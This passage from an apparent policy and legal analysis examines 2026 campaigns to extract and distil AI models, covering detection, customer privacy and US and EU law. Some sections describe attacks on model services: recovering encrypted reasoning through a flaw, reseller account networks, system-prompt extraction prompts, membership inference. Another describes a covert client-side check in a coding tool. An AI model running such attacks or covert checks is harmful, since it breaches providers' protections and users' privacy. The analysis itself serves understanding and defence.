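Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain part of this. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, then updated V3 in March and R1 in May. It released V3.1 in August and the final V3.2 in December 2025. DeepSeek could therefore have used answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in V3.2, which the agencies may have counted as V3. Even so, the period they give would end about three months too early, and the May update of R1 came out before either American model. The agencies most likely combined records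 from several periods and gave the wrong end date, but they have not said so.

The release dates of the listed models limit what the advisory can prove about the original R1 and V3, which drew worldwide attention because DeepSeek appeared to have trained them cheaply. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available before R1 came out, so the others can't have contributed to it. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that figure comes from the report on the first V3, and most of the listed models didn't exist when DeepSeek trained that model.

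The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI has published for anyone to download, so training on its answers doesn't require extraction from a confidential model. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot was already defending K3 against accusations of distillation in July. It would have had less than eight weeks to collect and use the data, which is possible for the last stages of training.

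This claim is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own report, published two days after the advisory. Anthropic wrote that only one of its cases, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos models. Infobae reports that Zhipu targeted Fable but soon gave up and turned to an older model, and that most of the questions Moonshot passed on went to Opus. Anthropic's report covers selected cases, and the agencies may have had other sources, so both accounts could be true. But the agencies' lists are too unreliable to establish which model learned from which. The errors cast much less doubt on the broader finding that large campaigns took place, for which the companies' traffic records are better evidence.

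The agencies also advise American companies to watch for accounts that use far more than expected for their subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual customers with the traffic of a large business. Companies can monitor these signs easily and without reading prompts. But a start-up that moves its whole product from another provider in one day would show the same signs, so they are better reasons to contact a customer than to ban one.

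### Bans, repairs and shared warnings

Closing accounts is the quickest response, but it rarely ends an extraction campaign. Anthropic describes networks of resellers in which a new account replaces each banned one, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. A ban still sets the extractor back, especially if the provider closes a whole group of linked accounts at once. It harms an honest customer more, because someone who has built a product on the model may lose their business.

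Nobody has published how often providers ban legitimate users by mistake. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of misuse. If 1% of these bans were mistaken, 114,000 people or businesses would have wrongly lost access. A provider could estimate its error rate by having people review a random sample of its bans, and publish the result without helping extractors much.

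Fixing a flaw affects every extractor who exploits it, without requiring the provider to identify any of them. After the July campaign, OpenAI closed the route for recovering encrypted reasoning and added checks to withhold answers that might expose reasoning. It also strengthened its controls on new accounts. However, a provider cannot use repairs to stop an extractor who simply collects ordinary answers, because the service is then working as intended.

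Providers also warn one another, since an extractor banned by one company may move to another. Urwin (2026), in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together against distillation. They can exchange indicators such as internet addresses or repeated prompts through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI gave the Forum its findings from July and warned that other companies' systems might have the same weakness. Such warnings are probably the clearest benefit of sharing, because a company can repair a flaw before anyone uses it, without putting any customer under suspicion.

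Sharing lists of suspicious customers is riskier. Suppose three providers each wrongly flag 1% of honest customers, and each bans anyone flagged by the others. If their mistakes are unrelated, almost 3% of honest customers would lose access to all three. Providers could reduce this risk by treating each other's warnings only as reasons to investigate. They would also need to share the reasons for a warning, since a customer who has permission to distil one provider's model may look like an extractor to another.

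### What monitoring reveals about customers

To detect extraction, a provider has to learn a good deal about all its customers. Anthropic was able to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot, which is useful evidence against those companies but also shows how much the data attached to a request can reveal about its sender. Xataka makes a similar point about the September report but adds that it doesn't mean Anthropic spies on everything its users do.

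Some of the people affected had never chosen to use Anthropic's service. Exame reports that the exchanges Anthropic examined contained sensitive information about individuals, large multinational companies and people linked to governments. Anthropic criticised the Chinese developers for sending it their customers' questions, and said this probably broke privacy laws. But Anthropic's own analysis of the traffic exposed those customers a second time. Someone who asked Kimi a medical question, for example, had no contract with Anthropic and no reason to read its privacy policy.

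Monitoring can also happen on the customer's computer. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) describes a check that Anthropic added to its programming tool without mentioning it in the release notes. If a user connected through a proxy (an intermediary server), the tool checked whether the computer's clock was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address contained the name of a Chinese website or AI developer. It sent Anthropic the results through tiny changes to the date format and an apostrophe in the system prompt, which users couldn't see.

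After a Reddit user exposed the check, an Anthropic employee called it an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation. He said the company had since developed stronger protections, and Anthropic removed the code. The check probably did little to stop serious extractors, since the person who discovered it thought a skilled one could easily bypass it. It also damaged trust in a tool that can read its users' files. Openly announcing such a check would make it somewhat less useful, but customers could then decide whether to accept it.

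The conflict is sharpest when a provider has promised to keep no data. Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, want contracts that require the provider to delete each prompt and answer as soon as it has replied. The provider can still examine each query as it arrives and count how many the account has sent. But a detector that compares 1,500 queries must store some information about the earlier ones, and an investigator who discovers an extraction campaign can't go back and read the accounts' earlier queries.

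One compromise is to keep the embeddings and delete the text. This would be enough for the detector that Liu and colleagues tested. But an embedding still reveals roughly what a query was about, and a contract that forbids keeping anything derived from a prompt would rule it out. A provider could instead keep only running averages for each account. These reveal less about any single query, though an average for a small clinic could still show which diseases it treats. The provider should state in the contract exactly what it keeps and for how long, because the two sides could otherwise interpret "no retention" differently.

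Keeping less data can also create new openings for extractors. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI leaves the encrypted reasoning with the customer's software to avoid storing it. The extractors in July exploited this. If OpenAI had kept the reasoning on its own computers, they would have had no encrypted copies, but OpenAI would have held more of every honest customer's data. A provider could offer no-retention contracts only to customers whose identity it has checked. Extractors would find these contracts harder to abuse, but all other customers would have less privacy.

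## What a provider can claim against an extractor

A provider that has traced a campaign to a particular company may want compensation, or a court order that stops the company from using what it collected. American law offers four main routes: copyright, contract, trade-secret law and computer-access law. Legislators and judges developed all four for other problems. As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have sued any company it accused that year, so lawyers must reason from older cases about websites, databases and software.

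### Copyright

To win a copyright claim, a provider would have to own a protected work that the extractor copied. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to have copyright, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In *Learning or Extraction?*, a post for a Berkeley law journal, Tiwari (2026) concludes that the answers a distiller collects have no protection.

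That is slightly overstated, because Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the work's only author, and the court left open how much a person must contribute for a work to be copyrighted. But this hardly helps the provider, because if anyone has contributed enough to an answer, it is probably the customer who wrote the prompt and edited the result. OpenAI's terms also transfer any rights the company has in the outputs to the customer, who in this case is the extractor.

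An extractor who trains a student model doesn't copy the teacher's parameters, so the provider's main copyright claim is likely to be over the system prompt. A person usually writes the prompt, so copyright may protect it if it is long and original, and someone who extracted and reused it might infringe.

An extractor could also plead fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training a model on lawfully obtained books was fair use. An extractor would argue that training on answers it had paid for is fair use too.

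### Contract

Tiwari calls contract law the most direct tool. The provider must show that the extractor agreed to its terms, broke them and caused a loss.

In its 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told customers not to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" or "reverse engineer, decompile or discover the source code or underlying components" of its services. The ban on competing models covers most commercial distillation, but it probably doesn't stop a hospital from training a small model to sort its own letters. The ban on reverse engineering better fits someone who solves for the weights of a scoring model.

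Breach of the provider's terms may be the easiest part of a claim to prove. Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each concluded that the extraction campaigns against them breached their terms, and the NSA, CISA and FBI took the same view in September.

The provider will find it harder to show that the extractor agreed to the terms, because a contract normally binds only the parties to it. An extractor who buys access through a cloud host has a contract with the host, so the developer relies on the host to pass on its terms. A buyer at a Chinese transfer station may never have seen those terms. The provider could sue the station's operator, but CNAS notes that such operators can reappear under new company names. SenseTime does not appear to have broken any promise to Anthropic by buying saved conversations. Anthropic could try to prove that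 such a buyer knowingly induced a reseller to break its contract, but it would need evidence of what the buyer knew.

Loss is also difficult to prove. If the extractors in Anthropic's first report paid for their queries, Anthropic received that money. The more serious loss is the customers who moved to a better rival model. To recover that loss, Anthropic would have to show how much of the rival's ability came from Claude. A provider can avoid some of this difficulty by setting a sum for each breach in its contract. American courts will usually enforce the sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment.

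### Whether the terms are enforceable

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that terms like these are largely unenforceable. A licence normally permits something that the owner could otherwise forbid, but a provider with no copyright in its model's outputs has nothing to license. It must rely on contract alone, and the US Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on building competitors is especially weak because courts are also suspicious of contracts that restrict competition. They note that, when they wrote, developers had suspended accounts but had never sued to enforce such terms.

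Courts disagree about when the Copyright Act overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought telephone listings on a disc and resold them online. An appeals court enforced the licence that came with the disc, although it assumed the listings had no copyright. It reasoned that, unlike copyright, a contract binds only those who accept it. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by the website Genius that Google had broken the site's terms by copying song lyrics from it. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court thought its contract claim too similar to a copyright claim.

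A provider can try to distinguish its terms from those of Genius. It lets customers quote and publish the answers, so it isn't claiming the usual rights of a copyright owner, and it only forbids them to use the answers to build a competitor. But the more this clause resembles a promise not to compete, the more open it is to the objection that it restricts competition. A court would probably be more willing to enforce it in a negotiated contract between a credit bureau and a bank than in terms that millions of people accepted by clicking a button.

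A provider can cite a clause in its published terms as the reason for closing an account, even if no court would enforce the clause. Most providers have so far used such clauses mainly for this purpose.

### Trade secrets

American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if its owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The owner must also show that someone acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal statute, counts bribery, misrepresentation and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy as "improper means" of acquiring a secret. It expressly excludes reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it.

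A company that buys a rival's lock can therefore take it apart and make a similar one, unless a patent prevents it. A patent gives an inventor about twenty years of exclusive use in return for publishing the invention. An inventor who keeps the invention secret has no time limit but risks a buyer working it out. An extractor can argue that it likewise bought answers and studied them.

The most useful precedent for providers is *Compulife v. Newman*. As Tiwari describes it, the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from Compulife's public website and built a competing service. A person collecting one quote every ten seconds without stopping would have needed more than 13 years. In 2020, an appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret even though anyone could see each quote, and that using a bot to collect "an otherwise infeasible amount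 of data" could be improper. In 2024, it upheld a finding that the defendants had acted improperly.

A distiller with a paid account is in a better position than the Compulife defendants. Compulife only implied that visitors could request quotes, whereas an API provider expressly sells its customers the right to send queries. The court also noted in 2024 that the defendants could not have collected the quotes without copying part of Compulife's copyrighted code, which a distiller does not need to do.

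The argument from scale is also of little help to the owners of small models. A person could type the few dozen queries needed to copy a logistic regression in an hour, although these queries recover the very weights that the owner kept secret. Millions of queries to a language model resemble the bot's queries in Compulife much more closely, but the student model has different parameters, so its owner can say that they never obtained the secret. Toner told the senators that distillation could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

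A provider's strongest claim may be over protected reasoning, because the provider withholds and encrypts it, and the extractors of July 2026 obtained it by exploiting a flaw. The provider would still have to show that the secrecy was valuable, and a defendant would probably cite the mixed results of OpenAI's own test to dispute that.

*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* also concerned hidden text. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service that answers doctors' questions, sued Pathway, a competitor, in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that a Pathway executive had posed as a doctor by using someone else's professional identification number, then sent prompts meant to make the service reveal its system prompt. Using a false identity is much easier to call misrepresentation than sending many queries from one's own account. But the dispute was about instructions OpenEvidence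 had written, so no outcome can settle whether a competitor may learn from the service's ordinary answers.

### How the deployment affects the claim

A provider must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the model secret, so its deployment becomes part of the case. A defendant's lawyer would ask what each answer contained, who could open an account and whether anyone monitored the traffic. Suppose a credit-scoring service returned exact probabilities to anonymous callers, accepted queries about invented borrowers and kept no logs. Tramèr and colleagues published a method for copying such a model in 2016, so the provider could hardly claim that the risk was unknown. A judge might well decide that it had not really tried to keep the model secret.

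A provider's protective measures do not have to be perfect. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a chemical plant DuPont was still building and took pictures that could have revealed a secret process. The appeals court sided with DuPont even though the flight was legal, and said the company did not have to pay for a roof over the unfinished plant. By the same reasoning, a provider should not have to remove confidence values or logprobs that honest customers need. Its claim would be much weaker if researchers had reported a flaw that was cheap to fix and it had done nothing.

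An identity check can help a provider show that the extractor used improper means, as well as that the provider took reasonable measures to protect the model. An extractor who lies to pass the check has used misrepresentation and can no longer claim that it openly bought a product and studied it. This may be a better reason to check identities than the amount of extraction the checks prevent.

Monitoring also helps a provider prove its claim. A provider that deletes every query immediately may be unable to show what the extractor took, so no-retention contracts could weaken a later claim. A credit bureau can make each business customer promise not to disclose or analyse the scores beyond what lending requires, but the provider of a public chatbot can't impose such terms because its customers routinely publish the answers.

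### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. Companies can sue under it, but they usually must have lost at least $5,000 within a year, including money spent investigating and repairing the damage.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who used his valid login to search a licence-plate database for money had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reasons. An extractor with a paid account and a valid key is in much the same position, so breaking the provider's terms is probably not enough to violate the Act.

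Fraud strengthens the provider's claim. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says computer-access charges may fit the 2026 campaigns better than trade-secret charges, because the extractors used false credentials to get around access restrictions. CNAS adds that this may also be wire fraud, which prosecutors would have to pursue. The case is clearest when the extractor used a stolen key and less clear when it used an account in a false name, because the provider did grant that account access.

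A written warning can help. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company violated the Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. A provider that knows who is behind a campaign should therefore close their accounts and tell them in writing that they no longer have permission.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. People used the credentials to make deepfake images without the subjects' consent. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A provider that won a judgment against defendants in several countries could still struggle to collect any money, as could one that won against a Chinese developer with few assets in the United States.

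### The double-standard objection

Many people find it hard to sympathise with the companies making these accusations. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) asks whether copying from outputs that nobody owns is theft or learning. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that writers, artists and publishers have widely accused the same developers of using their work without permission. After Anthropic's February report, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

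Just Security concedes that American developers often collected training data in ways that may have broken websites' terms, but argues that the Chinese developers' conduct differs because they used fraud to get past access restrictions. American authors can also sue American developers in American courts, and some have succeeded. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over its pirated copies of books. Just Security's main argument is that the government has an interest in keeping advanced abilities out of the Chinese military, however the companies themselves behaved.

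The fraud argument is good, but it applies only to extractors who lied or stole. A provider cannot use it against a competitor that opens an account in its own name, pays the full price and trains on the answers. The national-security argument may justify sanctions, but it does not give a private company a right to compensation.

If a provider persuaded a judge that collecting outputs on a large scale in breach of published terms was wrongful, websites could use the ruling against developers who had scraped them. A defendant would also ask to see how the provider had gathered its own training data. Providers may prefer bans and government action to lawsuits partly for these reasons, though none has said so.

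### What the American government has done

Testifying to Congress on 22 April 2026, Toner recommended measures, such as sharing threat intelligence, that would help against hacking and other misuse as well as extraction. She warned that companies should not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse to hide information about their models' risks. The next day, the White House issued a memo, NSTM-4, that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" and promised to help American companies defend themselves.

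A report by the US House committee on competition with China urged the Commerce Department to treat model extraction as industrial espionage and recommended referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that in July US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of this conduct could be intellectual property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitment. Later that month, a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Treasury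 Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and the Entity List "will be on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's export blacklist, and suppliers need a licence to send its members controlled American goods.

The table shows the status of the main measures at the start of December 2026. The details of the cyber-defence bill come from MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

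| Measure | Main effect | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Would make the government identify foreign extractors and consider sanctions | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April; no vote yet in the full House |
| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Would act against large-scale distillation by foreign entities | In the Senate Banking Committee since August; lawmakers circulated parts for the annual defence bill |
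| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | Would let Commerce control remote access to restricted technology | The House has passed it; not yet law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Would have the standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards against them | In the House Science Committee since 22 October |
| Commerce rule on overseas data centres | Requires licences for some centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

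The defence bill is probably the distillation bills' best chance in the short term, because any bill not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, but that does not mean they have agreed on the distillation provisions. Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the version the House had passed contained no comparable chip controls.

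No sanctions specifically for distillation appear to have followed Bessent's threat. Just Security proposes introducing them in stages. Commerce would start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The president would then use emergency powers to stop American cloud companies from supplying these developers with computing power for training, and to sanction the individuals and proxy services involved. If the developers continued distillation, the government would freeze their assets in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

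A big advantage of sanctions over a lawsuit is that Commerce can list a company without deciding whether a model's outputs are trade secrets. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American security or foreign-policy interests. This low standard is also a reason for caution, because a company on the Entity List has much less opportunity than a defendant in court to challenge errors like those in the September advisory.

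Both distillation bills apply only to foreign entities, so they would not cover an American company that trained on a rival's outputs. Tiwari wants Congress to treat systematic extraction as "improper means" when someone uses authorised access to replicate a competitor's model, with exceptions for research, interoperability testing and benchmarking. Courts would distinguish extraction from normal use by its volume, pattern and purpose. Detectors already measure volume and pattern, but with many false alarms, so a great deal would depend on proving purpose. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2025 that Congress make it a crime to distil a model intentionally in breach of its terms, which would let each company decide through its terms when its customers' distillation was criminal.

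The rule on overseas data centres, which is about chips, has probably hurt the accused developers more than any other measure so far. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects action against distillation to have the quicker effect, by slowing updates to existing models, and the loss of computing to do more damage to new flagships. Commerce can enforce the rule without proving distillation, so the rule applies equally to Chinese developers who never distilled a model.

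## What providers owe to people harmed by extraction

Blacklisting an extractor does not help a patient whose diagnosis has leaked or a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot repeats. These people will usually turn to the provider, which is easier to find than the extractor and more likely to be able to pay. Most have no contract with the provider, so they must rely on duties that the law imposes directly. The European Union imposes several such duties through its laws on privacy, AI, cybersecurity and defective products. The United States relies more on regulators and on judges' views of reasonable care.

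### Privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use personal data. For a model, the controller is usually the developer that trained it. A host that only runs the model on the controller's instructions is a "processor", which has its own security duties.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into a system's design. Article 32 requires them to test their security regularly and keep it "appropriate to the risk", taking account of the state of the art and the cost. Neither article mentions confidence values or query limits, so regulators have to decide case by case what a provider should have done. They can fine a provider up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching either article, and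 can order it to change or stop its service.

A controller must also report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must tell them too. The GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. This clearly covers a stolen database, but it is unsettled whether it covers a model that answers a query as designed and reveals that someone was in its training data. It probably should, because the person is equally exposed whether or not the model malfunctioned.

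### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in its parameters (EDPB, 2024). The GDPR may therefore apply to a model even if its developer argues that it is only a collection of numbers.

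For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, intentionally or not. Both assessments must cover all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including the time, money and technology available.

The likelihood of being identified must be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average. A model fails this standard if an attacker can confidently identify even a few patients.

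The regulators expect a developer to support a claim of anonymity with evidence. The table groups what the EDPB lists.

| Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Steps to avoid or limit the collection of personal data, and reasons for using each source |
| Preparation of data | Filtering, removal of unnecessary data, and use of anonymous or pseudonymised records, or reasons for not using them |
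| Training | Methods that reduce overfitting (fitting the training records too closely), and privacy techniques such as differential privacy |
| Outputs | Measures that make it harder to obtain personal data through queries |
| Engineering checks | Audits, code reviews and an analysis of why the chosen measures should work |
| Tests | Who attacked the model, when, how and with what results, covering membership inference, inversion, recall of training text and similar attacks |
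| Records | Risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice, the attackers considered, the ratio of training data to parameters, and what the developer told deployers about remaining risks |

None of this evidence is conclusive alone. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks tested. Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one open to the public. But they should also consider the risk from someone with direct access to the model, so a provider can't make a model anonymous just by rounding or filtering its answers. Differential privacy is a better basis for claiming that a model is anonymous because its guarantee also covers the parameters.

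If a regulator is not convinced that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule even if no one has extracted a record. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that national regulators may reach different conclusions because they do not all agree on what anonymity requires.

### Compensation for a leak

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, someone who suffers damage, including distress, because of an infringement can claim compensation from the controller or processor. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that an infringement alone is not enough.

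The most useful precedent for victims of extraction came later that year. Hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data about millions of people, one of whom sued the agency because she feared that criminals would misuse hers. The court held that such a fear can count as damage. It also held that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate. A successful attack did not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but the agency could not escape liability merely because criminals had carried out the attack.

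A fear of misuse still needs some basis to count as damage. In 2024, the same court considered a German electronics shop that had given a customer's papers to the wrong person, who returned them unread about half an hour later. It held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not damage. A patient who knows only that a published attack might work on a hospital's model is in a similar position, and would need some sign that someone had tried it.

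### AI and security law

The EU also has security rules for AI systems and for digital products generally. They differ in whether they cover the use of queries to copy a model or learn about its training data.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Covers extraction through queries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Probably |
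| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unclear |
| Code of practice for those models | Providers that sign it | Published 10 July 2025 | Apparently not, unless the extractor gets in without permission |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Not expressly |

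The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders "to alter their use, outputs or performance". Extraction alters none of these, but the article also requires technical measures, where appropriate, against attacks including "confidentiality attacks".

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret "confidentiality attacks" as attempts to extract information about the training data or the model itself. Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. It gives membership inference, which normally works through queries, as an example of an attack on a trained model (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu).

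Nolte and colleagues also propose treating a weakness as AI-specific if replacing the model with handwritten rules would remove it. Membership inference passes this test because handwritten rules have no training records to reveal. Copying a logistic regression may not pass, since an extractor could use the same equations to recover a handwritten scoring formula. On this reading, Article 15's list would protect the patients in the training data more securely than it would protect the owner of a simple model.

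The protection only has to be appropriate to the risks, and Lewis Silkin, a law firm, complains that the Act does little to explain what that means. Nolte and colleagues point out that a provider does not have to stop every attack. They add that Article 15(5) mentions only technical measures, whereas the GDPR also requires organisational ones. A provider could therefore argue that Article 15 doesn't require its staff to review suspicious accounts.

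A provider would find it hard to justify staying silent about a known weakness. Morgan Lewis (2024) explains that providers must tell the businesses that deploy a high-risk system about known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect its cybersecurity. A provider selling a hospital access to a model should therefore tell the hospital that the model's exact scores can help someone identify a patient.

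Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the largest general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Recital 115 mentions "model theft" and suggests securing the model's weights and servers, which fits the theft of a stored file much better than distillation from the model's answers. Nolte and colleagues infer that the recital's reference to cyberattacks includes everything listed in Article 15. If they are right, Article 55 also covers extraction through queries.

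By contrast, the European Commission's (2025) code of practice for these models expects that signatories will often at least match the state of the art in managing systemic risk. But its security commitment concerns "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", and it ends once the provider has published the parameters for download or securely deleted them. ASIS International describes safeguards against insiders that include background checks on staff who could access unreleased parameters. A distiller with an ordinary paid account never gains access to the parameters. One using stolen credentials might count as having unauthorised access, which would bring some of the 2026 campaigns within the code.

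The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to protect the confidentiality of data in their products, but it doesn't mention model extraction. It generally excludes medical devices and online services that are not part of a product, but it would cover a fitness watch that relies on its maker's own prediction API. For products that are also high-risk AI systems, the European Commission's *Recital 77* says the security assessment should consider attempts to alter the system's behaviour and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Privacy is one of those rights, so a manufacturer would be unwise to leave membership inference out of the assessment.

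Neither Act gives an injured person a right to compensation. The person can complain to regulators, who can fine the provider. The Commission proposed a separate directive on civil liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025, so victims have to rely on other laws.

### Product liability

Under product-liability law, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates these rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, before a correction in May 2026). Software counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet, so the rules can cover a prediction API.

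The directive covers only some kinds of damage.

| Damage to an individual | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Damage to property, unless used only for work | Yes |
| Destruction or corruption of data not used for work | Yes |
| Disclosure of private information | Not by itself |
| Purely financial loss, such as a refused loan | Not by itself |

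The European Union's rules therefore exclude loss of privacy, the most typical harm from training-data extraction. Their preamble distinguishes destroying data from leaking it and leaves compensation for leaks to the GDPR. A company whose model someone has copied can't claim compensation under them either, because only individuals can.

The directive could help victims when someone copies a detector. If a criminal copies a filter that blocks malicious software, uses the copy to find a program that gets through, and wipes a customer's family photographs, the loss counts as damage. Under Article 13, the filter's manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes on the grounds that a third party contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

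The customer would still have to show that the filter was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A filter that misses one malicious program in a million is probably not defective, but one that returned exact scores to anonymous callers might be, since people buy it to keep criminals out. The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but researchers have published attacks of this kind for years.

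Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If proof would still be excessively difficult for technical reasons, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Courts also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, though the manufacturer can rebut this. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, a breach of it may give some victims the benefit of this presumption. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the victim by contract. The victim has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable.

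### Recalled lyrics

Authors whose work a model reproduces can sue under copyright law. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced largely word for word in reply to simple requests. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court essentially upheld GEMA's claims on 11 November 2025, granting an injunction, damages and an order to provide information.

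CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court objected to the memorised lyrics in the model's parameters as well as to their reproduction in its answers. The court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for those answers because simple prompts had been enough to produce them and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model. An extractor who sends hundreds of altered requests to overcome a model's refusals contributes much more to the result. In such a case, OpenAI would have a better argument about the answers, but the finding about the parameters does not depend on the prompts.

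The court recognised that removing text from a trained model is difficult but still expected providers to prevent further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests filters, licences and retraining as possible measures. Härting, another law firm, warns that rights holders could also sue businesses that use such a model. However, the court dismissed a claim that wrongly attributing altered lyrics to the authors violated their personality rights. MME (2026) reports that the court did not consider the alterations a serious enough interference.

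OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, so the ruling was not final. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, may settle some of the same questions. A week before the Munich ruling, a British judge had taken a different view in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, holding that an image model that did not store copies of its training photographs was not itself an infringing copy.

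If the Munich ruling is upheld, songwriters will be in a stronger position than patients. GEMA could object to the copying itself, whereas a patient seeking compensation under the GDPR also has to prove damage.

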